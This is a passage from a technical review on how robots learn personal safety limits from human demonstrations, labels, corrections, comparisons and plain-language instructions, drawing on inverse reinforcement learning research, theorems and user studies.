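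During training, the policy maximises r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, then λc is itself an allowed cost function, and the algorithm can search for it directly. This turns the problem into ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimal value under this condition. A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 does not meet the condition, because doubling its output may take it outside the range. If the range restriction is removed, the performance guarantees that Kim and colleagues proved no longer apply.

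Researchers compared basic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a standard constraint-learning method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. They took expert demonstrations from an existing benchmark and trained each method five times per robot. They measured how many runs broke the limit and how much reward the robot earned before its first violation. Across the five robots, basic IRL had fewer violations than constraint learning on most statistics and earned at least as much reward.

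An improved version also earned significantly more reward. Most of the improvement came from keeping the learned cost close to zero in states the expert visited. However, results varied a lot between repetitions. The two approaches also used different algorithms to train their policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing λ. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that IRL is always better.

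Yue and colleagues then compared the approaches mathematically. In their analysis, a sample means trying one action in one state, then observing what happens and what the expert would have done. With S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, the number of samples that guarantees this accuracy grows as follows, apart from constants and logarithms:

$$n_{\text{penalty}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{constraint}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

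The second expression is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for the grid example's discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. It is larger because constraint learning also has to estimate whether each action would have earned more than the expert's. The expert's refusal to take an action suggests a limit only if that action would have earned more.

Both expressions are upper bounds. They show how many samples are sufficient, not how many are necessary, so they don't strictly prove that penalties need fewer. The experiments point the same way, though, because the penalty method learned faster in the original environments. It then failed when the environment changed:

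| Test | What changed | Learned penalty | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grids, hard limit | Reward rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and random moves from 5% to 10% | Unsafe | Safe |
| One grid, soft limit | Reward rose from 1 to 1.2 or 1.4 | Safe | Safe |
| One grid, soft limit | Reward rose from 1 to 1.6, 1.8 or 2 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Simulated running robot | Reward rose by 10%, and sensor readings became noisy | Unsafe | Transferred better |

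In the soft-limit test, the penalty failed once the reward was 60% higher. With the running robot, it failed when the reward was 10% higher and there was some noise, although the test can't show which of the two was responsible.

The learned constraint's guarantee is narrower than the table may suggest. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint blocks an action that breaks the true limit in the new task if the action also broke that limit in the original task and earned more reward there than the expert did. If tilting the cup saves the robot time when it waters plants but never did when it served coffee, the learned constraint does not protect against spills.

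Soft constraints can also fail when the dynamics change. In another of the paper's examples, adapted here to omit discounting, entering a square has a true cost of 1, and the average cost must stay below 0.8. An algorithm learns a cost of 0.85, which is enough to forbid a route that always enters the square. In the new environment, the robot slips sideways 10% of the time and misses the square. The route's average learned cost falls to 0.765, so the robot takes it, but the average true cost is 0.9, which still breaks the limit.

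The two papers disagree more about how to use the learned function than about how to learn it. Yue and colleagues add it, unchanged, to the new task's reward as a penalty. Hugessen and colleagues would treat it as a cost in the new task, set a ceiling on that cost and search for a new λ. In the small grid, λ would rise until the robot went around the forbidden square, whether the goal was worth 20 points or 2,000. Hugessen and colleagues therefore see no loss in transferability, and the tests by Yue and colleagues don't refute this because they did not include the search for a new λ.

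The reply works only if the learned function behaves like a cost, meaning it is positive where the limit applies and zero elsewhere. Hugessen and colleagues' improved version encourages this. The corrections that Yue and colleagues analyse may be positive or negative anywhere, so a ceiling on them would not reproduce the limit. The designer also has to choose the ceiling. If it is zero, a cost of 0.01 on a harmless state is enough to forbid that state.

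The evidence favours the simpler method for a robot that will keep its task. If the robot will get new tasks, the limit needs to stay a constraint when the reward changes, but ordinary IRL may still be a good way to learn it. Hugessen and colleagues give the argument for this combination, but their benchmark comparison did not test it on new tasks.

### What labels can add

Labels remove some of these ambiguities because users judge the behaviour directly. If a user labels a run that passes over the book as unsafe, the algorithm can use that label without knowing the task reward or assuming why the user went around the book. A barrier function fitted to such labels also restricts the robot's commands however large the task reward is.

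Labels on single runs are less suited to soft limits. A reader who accepts the route over the book in 75% of runs would have to label each such run safe, because no single run breaks the limit. They could express the limit only by judging a whole series of runs or by stating the percentage.

Labels can also mark the failure set itself, which safe demonstrations never enter. What counts as a spill doesn't depend on which robot caused it, so labels like those in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with the sweets remain valid for a new arm. An algorithm can then calculate, or at least approximate, the new arm's inevitable-failure set from a model of how that arm moves.

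This depends on what the labeller means by "unsafe". They may mean that harm has happened, that it has become unavoidable, or that the situation feels too close to harm. The label is the same word in each case. Take the car with strong brakes, approaching the wall at 10 m/s, and suppose the system records the positions that a person labels unsafe but not the speeds. An algorithm could treat these positions as harm and add the stopping distance, or it could treat them as the complete limit and start braking at the edge. The table shows where braking starts:

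| What "unsafe" meant | Positions labelled unsafe | Algorithm adds the stopping distance | Algorithm brakes at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has hit the wall | 0 m | 10 m | 0 m, so it crashes |
| The car can no longer stop | Under 10 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| The car feels too close | Under 15 m | 25 m | 15 m |

If the person meant that the car had hit the wall, only the first algorithm is safe. If they meant that the car could no longer stop, the first algorithm counts the braking distance twice. Recording speed would prevent this, because the labels would then cover the inevitable-failure set itself. A car outside that set can always stay out of it, so the algorithm would add nothing.

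In the last row, knowing what the person meant is not enough to decide whether 15 m is the correct limit. They may not want the car within 15 m, in which case it has to start braking at 25 m, or they may only want it to be slowing down by that point, in which case 15 m is correct. If the aim is perceived safety, a state that feels too close belongs to the failure set because the unease is itself the harm, but the same state may be perfectly safe if the aim is to prevent collisions.

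People may also switch between meanings. Coroiu and colleagues suspected that participants did this when they approved distances that felt too small. A designer could reduce the confusion by asking separately whether anything harmful happened and whether the robot came closer than the person would like.

Separate answers would also make it clearer what to do when the robot changes. The record of actual harm could stay, and the algorithm would only have to recalculate the stopping distances. The answers about comfort might have to be collected again, because a new robot may move differently and make different sounds.

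## What happens when people's demonstrations and labels are wrong or change?

Users steer badly, misjudge danger, disagree with one another and change their minds. Some of these problems make a robot too cautious, while others remove protection that someone needs.

### Clumsy detours

A method that infers limits from people's detours has to assume that they had a reason for them. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues assume that the demonstrator behaves almost as well as possible. If not, they expect the method to learn a different constraint that makes the clumsy behaviour look like the best available. They did not test this, but they tried the method on a grid where moves sometimes went astray. The learned constraint improved with a little of this noise but got worse with too much.

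The two routes for the coffee arm show how misleading a clumsy run can be. If the route over the book is four steps shorter, Scobee and Sastry's model gives a user a 2% chance of taking the detour without a limit, so one detour makes a limit 56 times as likely. Now suppose that a novice with a joystick drifts onto the long route by accident in 20% of runs. The chance of a detour without a limit is then

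$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.018 \approx 0.21$$

and one detour makes a limit only about 5 times as likely. An algorithm that ignores accidents overstates the evidence more than tenfold. More demonstrations help if the accidents are random, because sooner or later the user will take the short route. They don't help if the joystick always pulls to the same side.

Methods that need only safe demonstrations avoid this mistake. Lindner and colleagues' method, which allows any mixture of demonstrated behaviour, doesn't depend on why somebody took a route. A wobbly but safe run can help, because it shows more of what the user accepts. But if the user brushes past the reader's hand by mistake, the method treats that as permitted too.

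Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty for each limit instead of a ban. One careless run over the book then only lowers the estimated penalty, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it would rule out the ban. The drawback of penalties is that a large enough reward can outweigh them.

Another option is to screen demonstrations before learning from them. *Breaking the Tie* (Tripathi, 2023) infers a reward from a user's runs, derives a policy from it and compares that policy's scores with those of the best policy. Behaviour fails the test if it scores below the range that contains 95% of the best policy's runs. In a grid game and a driving simulation, this removed demonstrations that ended in a crash. However, the test requires the true reward, including the penalty for crashing. A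 designer who knows that penalty already knows much of the safety limit. The test could also reject a careful user whose long detours lose too many points.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Ideally, an algorithm would learn a user's wishes and mistakes from the same data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough for this. The paper describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and for any reward, some planner would produce that policy.

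Suppose a user always guides the arm around the reader's hand. At least four explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| To keep the arm away from the hand | Competently |
| To hit the hand | By always doing the opposite of what would work |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed routine |
| To make exactly these movements | By taking whatever pays most at each moment |

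All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further demonstrations can't separate them.

Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to a realistic account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second explanation reverses both parts of the first, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The last two explanations have some of the shortest possible programs because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to include many biases and their sizes, so its program is probably longer. The authors argue this last point informally, and their whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

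An algorithm therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how rationally they pursue it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The designer of a coffee robot can safely assume that nobody is trying to hit the reader, but can't derive this assumption from the recordings.

Learning from labels also requires an assumption about people's behaviour, since a person might press the wrong button. But the assumption that people's labels mostly match their judgments is much weaker than the assumption that they steer almost perfectly.

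### How much harm does a small error do?

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can improve a demonstrator model by adding human biases by hand or by trying to learn the model from data. Neither will make the model perfect, so it matters whether an almost correct one is good enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person deviates from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

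Their second theorem is more encouraging. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ the inferred ones. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where D measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the bound. The main condition, whose strength is c, is roughly that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. This holds for many natural biases, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task where it fails.

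The researchers tested the idea with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The participants generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that expected near-perfect piloting therefore misjudged where they wanted to land. The error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the real human behaviour into the algorithm's model of the pilots. Designers rarely have such an accurate record of people's behaviour, and the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

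Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank every pair of policies in opposite order. They instead compare how rewards rank policies, and reach a bleaker result:

| What the model has slightly wrong | Guarantee for the inferred reward |
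|---|---|
| The person's behaviour | None |
| How much the person discounts later rewards | None, and it may be almost unrelated to the true reward |
| How actions change the state | None, and it may be almost unrelated to the true reward |
| How noisy the person's choices are | It still ranks policies correctly |

The result for discounting follows from potential shaping, because the amounts added for entering a state and subtracted for leaving it cancel out at only one discount factor. Suppose an algorithm assumes a factor of 0.99 and adds an adjustment of 1,000 points for some state, which doesn't affect behaviour at that factor. If the person's true factor is 0.98, then 10 points (0.01 × 1,000) fail to cancel each time the robot enters the state. The adjustment can be any size, so a tiny error in the factor can produce a huge error in the reward.

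The last row of the table doesn't apply to constraint learning with a known reward. In ordinary IRL, assuming the wrong noise level only changes the scale of the inferred reward. If the reward is fixed, its scale can't change to compensate, so the error affects the inferred limits instead.

Both papers can be right, because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the bad cases. A coffee robot that knows its task and needs to learn only a minimum distance has very few possibilities to choose from. It may be much less fragile than the theorems suggest, but neither paper analyses constraint learning.

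### Choices under risk

The usual model of demonstrators can be wrong when outcomes are uncertain. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 50 people online which of two towers they would build with a robot arm. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most people chose the stable tower.

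In a laboratory version, ten people chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A noisy reward-maximiser would choose it at most half the time, at any noise level. However, the options differed by only one point. When the researchers made the difference large in a related survey about driving, people chose the better option in 93% of cases.

Kwon and colleagues predicted these choices better with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In this model, people give extra weight to rare events and to losses. The value of an outcome x is

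$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0\end{cases}$$

with the values that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use the same values, and their formula for probabilities turns a 1% chance of loss into a weight of about 6%.

Suppose the coffee arm's fast route scores half a point more than the slow route but has a 1% chance of a collision that loses 10 points. On average the fast route is better by about 0.4 points. But in the model, the possible collision counts for −0.97 and the half-point gain for only 0.51, so the user takes the slow route. An algorithm that assumes people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities would conclude that this user's penalty for a collision is at least 50 points. The robot would learn too large a penalty because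 the user gave too much weight to a small probability.

Tung and colleagues tested the effect on learning in a simulation of a robot among pedestrians, where artificial users compared actions whose outcomes varied. When these users had the bias, an algorithm that modelled it learned a better reward than a simpler one that didn't, and more data did not eliminate the difference. When the users had no bias, the simpler algorithm did better. The researchers have not yet tested this with people.

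Whether the bias is an error depends on the purpose of the limit. A robot should respect people's dislike of small risks if the limit is meant to keep them comfortable, but correct for it if the limit is meant to reflect the physical chance of harm.

### When a harmful run looks safe

People both overestimate and underestimate danger. In the driving survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light. Most said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. Based on the fitted model, they seem to have overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. The spacecraft pilots made the opposite error when they underestimated gravity.

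Hong and colleagues also cite findings that people underestimate inertia in moving objects and overestimate their control over random events. Somebody who underestimates a robot arm's inertia will expect the arm to stop sooner than it can. None of this evidence comes from people judging a robot beside them, so it can't show how often people make either error in that situation.

A wrong "safe" label can be especially harmful in the simplified form of Prabhakar and Billard's 2021 algorithm, which allows slack only for failed runs. If a user labels one close pass safe and nine passes through the same states unsafe, the barrier function h must still be positive in those states. A wrong "unsafe" label is easier to correct, because safe runs through the same states override it.

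If every command has to pass both the personal filter and the engineered ones, as Prabhakar and Billard propose, the consequences depend on the kind of mistake:

| User's label | Engineered limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Forbids the behaviour | The robot avoids it, whatever the user thinks |
| Unsafe | Allows the behaviour | The robot avoids it and may lose time |
| Safe | Doesn't cover this kind of harm | Nothing prevents the harm |

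The last row shows the serious gap. A limit on contact force doesn't prevent hot coffee from scalding somebody, and the main industrial standard doesn't apply to household robots. The engineered limits therefore have to cover every serious harm that a user might fail to recognise. Users can then ask for more caution through their labels without anyone's safety depending on those labels.

Two filters can also conflict, even if each works on its own. Suppose the arm has to fit between a hand and a shelf 45 cm away. The user wants 40 cm between the arm and the hand, and the engineers require 10 cm between the arm and the shelf. No position satisfies both. The paper doesn't work out such cases, but a designer could give the engineered limit priority:

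$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u,\;\delta\ge0}\quad & \lVert u-u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 + M\delta^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \dot h_{\text{engineer}} \ge -\alpha(h_{\text{engineer}})\\ & \dot h_{\text{user}} \ge -\alpha(h_{\text{user}}) - \delta\end{aligned}$$

The filter may relax the user's limit by δ, with a large penalty M, but it may never relax the engineers' limit. In the example, the arm could wait 10 cm from the shelf and 35 cm from the hand. That would be reasonable if the user's 40 cm limit is only for comfort, but dangerous if the user knows about a hazard that the engineers overlooked.

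### Limits that everyone shares

When several people teach one robot, their runs may differ because they want different things, even if they all respect the same limits. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate the two. Their method, MOCI, assumes that the demonstrators belong to K types. Each type has its own reward R_k, and all types obey the same set of bans C. The probability of a run that obeys C is

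$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

where π_k is the share of demonstrators who belong to type k, and Z_k(C) is the sum of e^{R_k} over all the runs that C permits. Runs that break C have probability zero. Nobody has to say which person produced which run, because the algorithm works this out by repeating three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each run is to come from each type.
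2. It adjusts each type's reward to fit the runs that probably belong to it.
3. It considers the states that nobody visited and bans the one whose removal makes the whole collection of runs most probable. It continues until another ban would improve the fit too little.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with simulated demonstrators. Half preferred to walk on grass and half on rocks, and none could enter water. From 20 unlabelled runs, MOCI recovered both preferences and the ban on water. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. MOCI also incorrectly classified as forbidden some harmless squares that no demonstrator had visited.

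Separating the types was not the main reason for this accuracy. The researchers ran the same algorithm 50 times with one type and 50 times with two:

| Types assumed | Error in the bans | True bans found | Inferred bans that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0267 | 93.5% | 85.7% |
| Two | 0.0233 | 95.5% | 86.9% |

The second type improved the bans only slightly, by much less than the results varied between repetitions. MOCI's advantage over the earlier methods must therefore come mostly from something else. One possible reason is that MOCI learns the rewards, whereas at least one earlier method assumes a fixed reward.

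The designer also has to choose K in advance. If it is too low, the algorithm may merge different people into one distorted reward, and if it is too high, it may split one type into two.

MOCI's assumptions are a bigger obstacle to learning personal safety limits, because it lets rewards vary between people but assumes everyone shares the same limits. Suppose one user keeps the coffee arm 40 cm from the hand and another allows 15 cm. The second user's runs visit the states in between, so the algorithm can't ban those states for anybody. It would treat the first user's 40 cm as a preference, which a more rewarding task could outweigh. The shared limit therefore can't be stricter than the least cautious person's behaviour, and one careless run is enough to loosen it for everyone.

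### When a user's tolerance changes

Prabhakar and Billard expect users to accept more risk as they become familiar with a robot, which is why they propose relabelling old runs instead of recording new ones. Watching 20 runs of 20 seconds each takes less than seven minutes, so users could relabel them often and the safety limit could change gradually.

They give no data on how tolerance changes. The tower experiment is weak evidence that practice doesn't quickly remove caution. Its ten laboratory participants saw how often the towers fell during ten practice trials, and six of the participants had worked with the robot before. Most still built the stable tower. But this was a choice about points in a single session, which may have little to do with comfort near a robot over months.

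People sometimes change a label even though their tolerance for risk hasn't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people who rated clips good or bad changed 24% of their answers within about half an hour. The rate may differ for safety labels, but at 24%, a user who relabeled 20 runs would change about five labels even if their tolerance stayed the same.

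Accidentally changing a label from unsafe to safe matters more than the reverse. Because safe labels are firm in Prabhakar and Billard's algorithm, changing a single run's label to safe can make the algorithm treat a region as safe. To exclude that region again, perhaps after a fright, the user has to relabel every safe run that passes through it. A designer could compensate by tightening the limit after one new "unsafe" label and loosening it only when the user has confirmed a new "safe" label on another day.

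Old runs also limit how far relabelling can move the boundary. If the closest recorded pass was 20 cm from the hand, relabelling gives no direct evidence about passes at 10 cm. A user who is now comfortable with 10 cm would need to see new runs.

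## Do corrections, comparisons or plain language work better than labels?

Instead of relabeling old runs, a user whose tolerance has changed could push the robot's arm back when it comes too close, choose the better of two paths, stop the robot, or tell it to keep away from their hand. Researchers have tested all of these inputs, but mostly to teach robots preferences rather than limits.

### What one push rules out

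In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let people correct a robot while it moves. The robot uses model predictive control, which means it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The user pushes the robot, and the algorithm uses the direction of the push but not its strength.

The designer chooses features of the robot's motion, such as closeness and speed, and the algorithm looks for the weight of each feature in the user's limit. At first it considers a wide range of weights possible. Each push narrows the range because the algorithm makes two assumptions about the user:

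- In the user's view, the robot was still safe when they pushed it.
- On average, a push gains more in safety than it loses in task performance. A gain in safety counts for more when the robot is near the limit.

Suppose the coffee arm's limit depends on its closeness c to the reader's hand and its speed v, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\theta_1 c + \theta_2 v < 1$$

If both weights lie between 0 and 1, the possible limits form a square, and the algorithm starts with the guess in the middle, (0.5, 0.5). The arm has a closeness of 0.5 and a speed of 0.5 when the user pushes against its motion to slow it down. If slowing down costs one point of task score per unit of speed, and the algorithm gives safety and the task equal weight, the second assumption requires

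$$1 \le \frac{\theta_2}{1 - 0.5\,\theta_1 - 0.5\,\theta_2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \theta_1 + 3\theta_2 \ge 2$$

The numerator is the safety gained per unit of slowing, and the denominator is the remaining margin. This rules out the half of the square in which speed matters least. The first assumption rules out nothing more here. The algorithm then moves to (0.5, 0.75), the centre of the largest ellipse that fits in the remaining half. Speed now counts for more than before, while closeness counts the same.

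The dividing line always passes through the current guess, so if the guess is central, a push in any direction removes a substantial part of the range. Xie and colleagues state that with r weights, each push removes at least 1/r of what remains. This is slightly too optimistic for two weights, since a line through the centre of a triangle can leave five-ninths of it rather than half. With ten weights, the guarantee is only a tenth, so halving the range could take seven pushes.

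In a simulated test with two weights, the algorithm needed 12 corrections on average. A method that also used the strength of each correction needed about 240.

However, the range never grows again, so a push in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the correct limit. Xie and colleagues say mistaken corrections were the main reason for failures in their user studies. The algorithm can at least detect when its initial range didn't include the correct limit, because its estimates then move towards the edge of that range.

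### Fifteen people correct a robot

The same 15 people from Arizona State University took part in all three studies by Xie and colleagues. They used a keyboard to correct a simulated drone and a simulated arm, and pushed a real arm by hand. Most had never operated robot hardware.

| Task | Trials per person | Average corrections in successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flies through a gate | 10 | 15.7 | 89.3% |
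| Simulated arm reaches through a slot | 10 | 16.5 | 89.3% |
| Real arm pours water while moving | 5 | 6.9 | 84.0% |

These trials checked what the robot did, whereas SECURE's user study collected only ratings and comments. But the check for the pouring task was loose. A trial succeeded if the arm poured more than 50 grams of water into a sink, and the researchers report no figures for spills.

The participants also taught limits with a visible right answer, such as the edges of a gate, and not how close the robot could come to them. The drone learned only the gate's top edge because all its targets were above the gate. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a target is below it. Kim and colleagues' method has the same problem when all its demonstrations come from one task.

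Corrections also require the user to be present when the robot is close to doing something unsafe. The researchers sealed the pot's nozzle while people taught the real arm, but a user can't always remove the hazard. A user who labels a video doesn't have to be near the robot.

### What a choice between two paths reveals

Suppose one path for the coffee arm passes 40 cm from the reader's hand and takes six seconds, while another passes 25 cm away and takes four. A user who chooses the first must value the extra 15 cm more than the two seconds. An algorithm can combine many such choices to estimate how a user weighs distance against time.

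When a user chooses between a path that keeps a distance of 25 cm and one that keeps a larger distance, the choice does not show whether 25 cm is acceptable. Users who require at least 20, 30 and 50 cm might all choose the wider path, although the first user would accept both paths, the second only the wider one and the third neither. More comparisons don't solve this, because they only show how a user ranks the paths, and adding the same number to every path's score leaves that ranking unchanged.

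A few labels could show where the safety limit falls in a ranking. If a user has ranked 15 runs from safest to riskiest, the limit can fall in 16 places, and four well-chosen labels of safe or unsafe are enough to find the right one, assuming the user is consistent.

Chang, Kutbi and colleagues, in *A Shared Autonomy Approach for Wheelchair Navigation Based on Learned User Preferences*, taught a robotic wheelchair by having the user click on one of several planned paths to a destination. With k paths, a click shows that the user prefers the chosen path to each of the other k − 1, but not how the user would rank those others. The algorithm then scored new paths by features such as their length, turns, narrow passages and distance from people.

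The study had only two users. In simulation, the system picked their preferred path in 76% to 97% of cases, depending on the user and the setting. It asked the user when the two best paths had similar scores, which happened in 2% to 12% of cases. Chang and colleagues state that their system does not classify paths as acceptable or unacceptable. So it would choose the best available path even if the user found every path frightening.

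In *Learning to Navigate Robotic Wheelchairs from Demonstration*, Kutbi, Sun and colleagues followed this up with 14 able-bodied people, who drove the wheelchair instead of clicking on paths. Every half metre, the algorithm treated the driver's route as better than up to seven alternatives. After training on some people's driving in two real rooms, it predicted other people's routes there with 86% accuracy. After training only in simulation, it was 78% accurate in the real rooms. Separate models for each person reached 89% and 78% respectively, so personal data helped little.

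Comparisons can also be difficult to make. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) describes comparing or ranking demonstrations as extremely hard for naive users, especially when the demonstrations are incomplete. Xie and colleagues add that people may struggle to choose between two equally poor runs, which are common early in learning.

### Showing the robot a better run

Users can also create the better option themselves. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, had 14 people teach an arm how to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. Six had used robot arms before. After watching the robot's attempt, a user could guide the arm through a run they preferred, and the algorithm updated its weights θ:

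$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\text{user's run}) - \Phi(\text{robot's run})\big)$$

Here Φ adds up features such as height above the table and closeness to the obstacle over a whole run, and α sets the size of the update. If the user stays further from the obstacle than the robot did, the weight on closeness falls.

Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the arm before they were satisfied. Most needed no further demonstrations when the start, goal or obstacle moved, although one person gave three rounds of feedback in the first layout. They reported little mental or physical effort.

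Avaei and colleagues' robot learned preferences, and their results show why preferences can't replace a safety limit. If a user strongly prefers the arm to stay close to an object, the best-scoring path may briefly collide with it. They found that adjusting the collision penalty only partly solves this, because a large enough penalty starts to override what the user wanted.

### What a stop reveals about the moments before it

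A user who stops the robot gives an unsafe label with a time attached. If the coffee arm takes five steps per second, the user stops it at step 60, and people take 0.2 to 1 second to react, the cause probably lies between steps 55 and 59. If the user was watching, they apparently tolerated the earlier steps.

An algorithm has to allow for the user's reaction time. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 10 to 50 cm before the user stops it, so using its position at the stop as the limit would make the limit too lax. If the user anticipates trouble and stops the arm early, the limit would be too strict.

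In simulation, Xie and colleagues compared their directional method with an algorithm that assumes people are more likely to stop a robot as it nears the limit. That algorithm learned the limit well when the simulated feedback came near the limit, but failed when the feedback came much earlier. The directional method worked in both cases. In the user studies, participants could reset the simulated robots when they considered them unsafe, but the algorithm did not learn from these resets. The studies therefore don't show how well an algorithm could learn a limit from people's stops.

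### Limits stated in words

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, turn a sentence into a safety limit for a mobile robot in three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of limit, the object, the minimum distance and the maximum speeds.
2. A vision system finds the object in the robot's camera images and marks it on a map.
3. A safety filter enforces the limit.

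GPT-4o received 12 instructions, five times each. It produced the correct limit in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. This is encouraging, since a question is much safer than a wrong guess. But the test was small, and the instructions did not come from a study of ordinary users.

The researchers also ran the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, five times per instruction. The table shows most of the results:

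| Type of instruction | Example | Robot kept to the limit | Robot also reached its goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 92% |
| Distance | Maintain a 0.25 m margin from cars | 100% | 80% |
| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 90% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warning | Fruits can fall from the trees | 100% | 60% |

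When warnings were vague, the robot failed only by running out of time, either because it had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding its commands. Feng and colleagues also combined their filter with an earlier method from *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024). When they told the robot to avoid certain objects or areas, oversized forbidden areas made it run out of time in 45% of runs with the earlier method and 5% with their own.

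A robot that takes requests in plain language still has to turn them into numbers. If a user asks the robot to stay away from chairs, GPT-4o has to choose a distance. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar choices for an assistive arm that takes spoken requests. "Go slower" halves the arm's speed by default. A request about part of the body has its full effect at that point, 61% of it at 7 cm and 14% at 14 cm. If someone asks the arm to go slower near their elbow and means within 30 cm, they will notice almost no change at 30 cm.

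Eighteen older adults successfully used this system to change the arm's position, speed and force during three tasks. They rated it as more interactive and transparent when it replied. If a request is unclear, such as "This doesn't feel good", the system asks a question and leaves the planned motion unchanged. For a safety limit, it would be better to slow down or stop while waiting for an answer. The requests also adjusted a planned movement without setting a limit for later ones.

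People may also leave out part of what they mean. In *Distill* (2026), only about 3% of participants' written instructions to a robot contained a condition. Many safety limits are conditional. For example, the coffee arm should slow down if the reader reaches for the book. But these participants were describing tasks, and people might mention more conditions when asked about safety. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) also studied task instructions, from 50 students with no robotics experience.

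*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes two ways that translating words into formal limits can fail. If the translation makes several rules too rigid, they may contradict each other and leave the robot with no permitted plan. If the translation misses something the user took for granted, the robot may obey the rule as written and still do what the user wanted to prevent.

### Combining words with examples

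Words are good at identifying what a limit is about, and examples can show how much is acceptable. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines the two. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, extends that feature to all electronics and removes features that don't matter. Demonstrations then determine the features' weights, but the method learns a reward rather than a limit.

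In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), the robot sometimes asks whether it is blocking the user's view. It stores each answer with its joint positions and trains a classifier to recognise positions that leave the view clear. The answers are labels, but they are much clearer than "unsafe" because the question is specific.

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language to choose the task and demonstrations to learn the safety limit. A language model splits a command such as "stack all cubes" into short steps. Another model converts the description of each step into a list of numbers, which a learned function turns into weights for the robot's objective. The algorithm infers the limit, which is the same for every step, from alternatives that score better than the demonstrations, much as Chou and colleagues did.

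In 50 simulated runs of each task, the robot arm stacked cubes in 88%, built a pyramid in 80%, formed the letter L in 60% and wiped a pan in 94%. Collisions caused failures in up to 10% of runs. These figures measure how often the arm finished the task, not how often it applied the limit a user had in mind.

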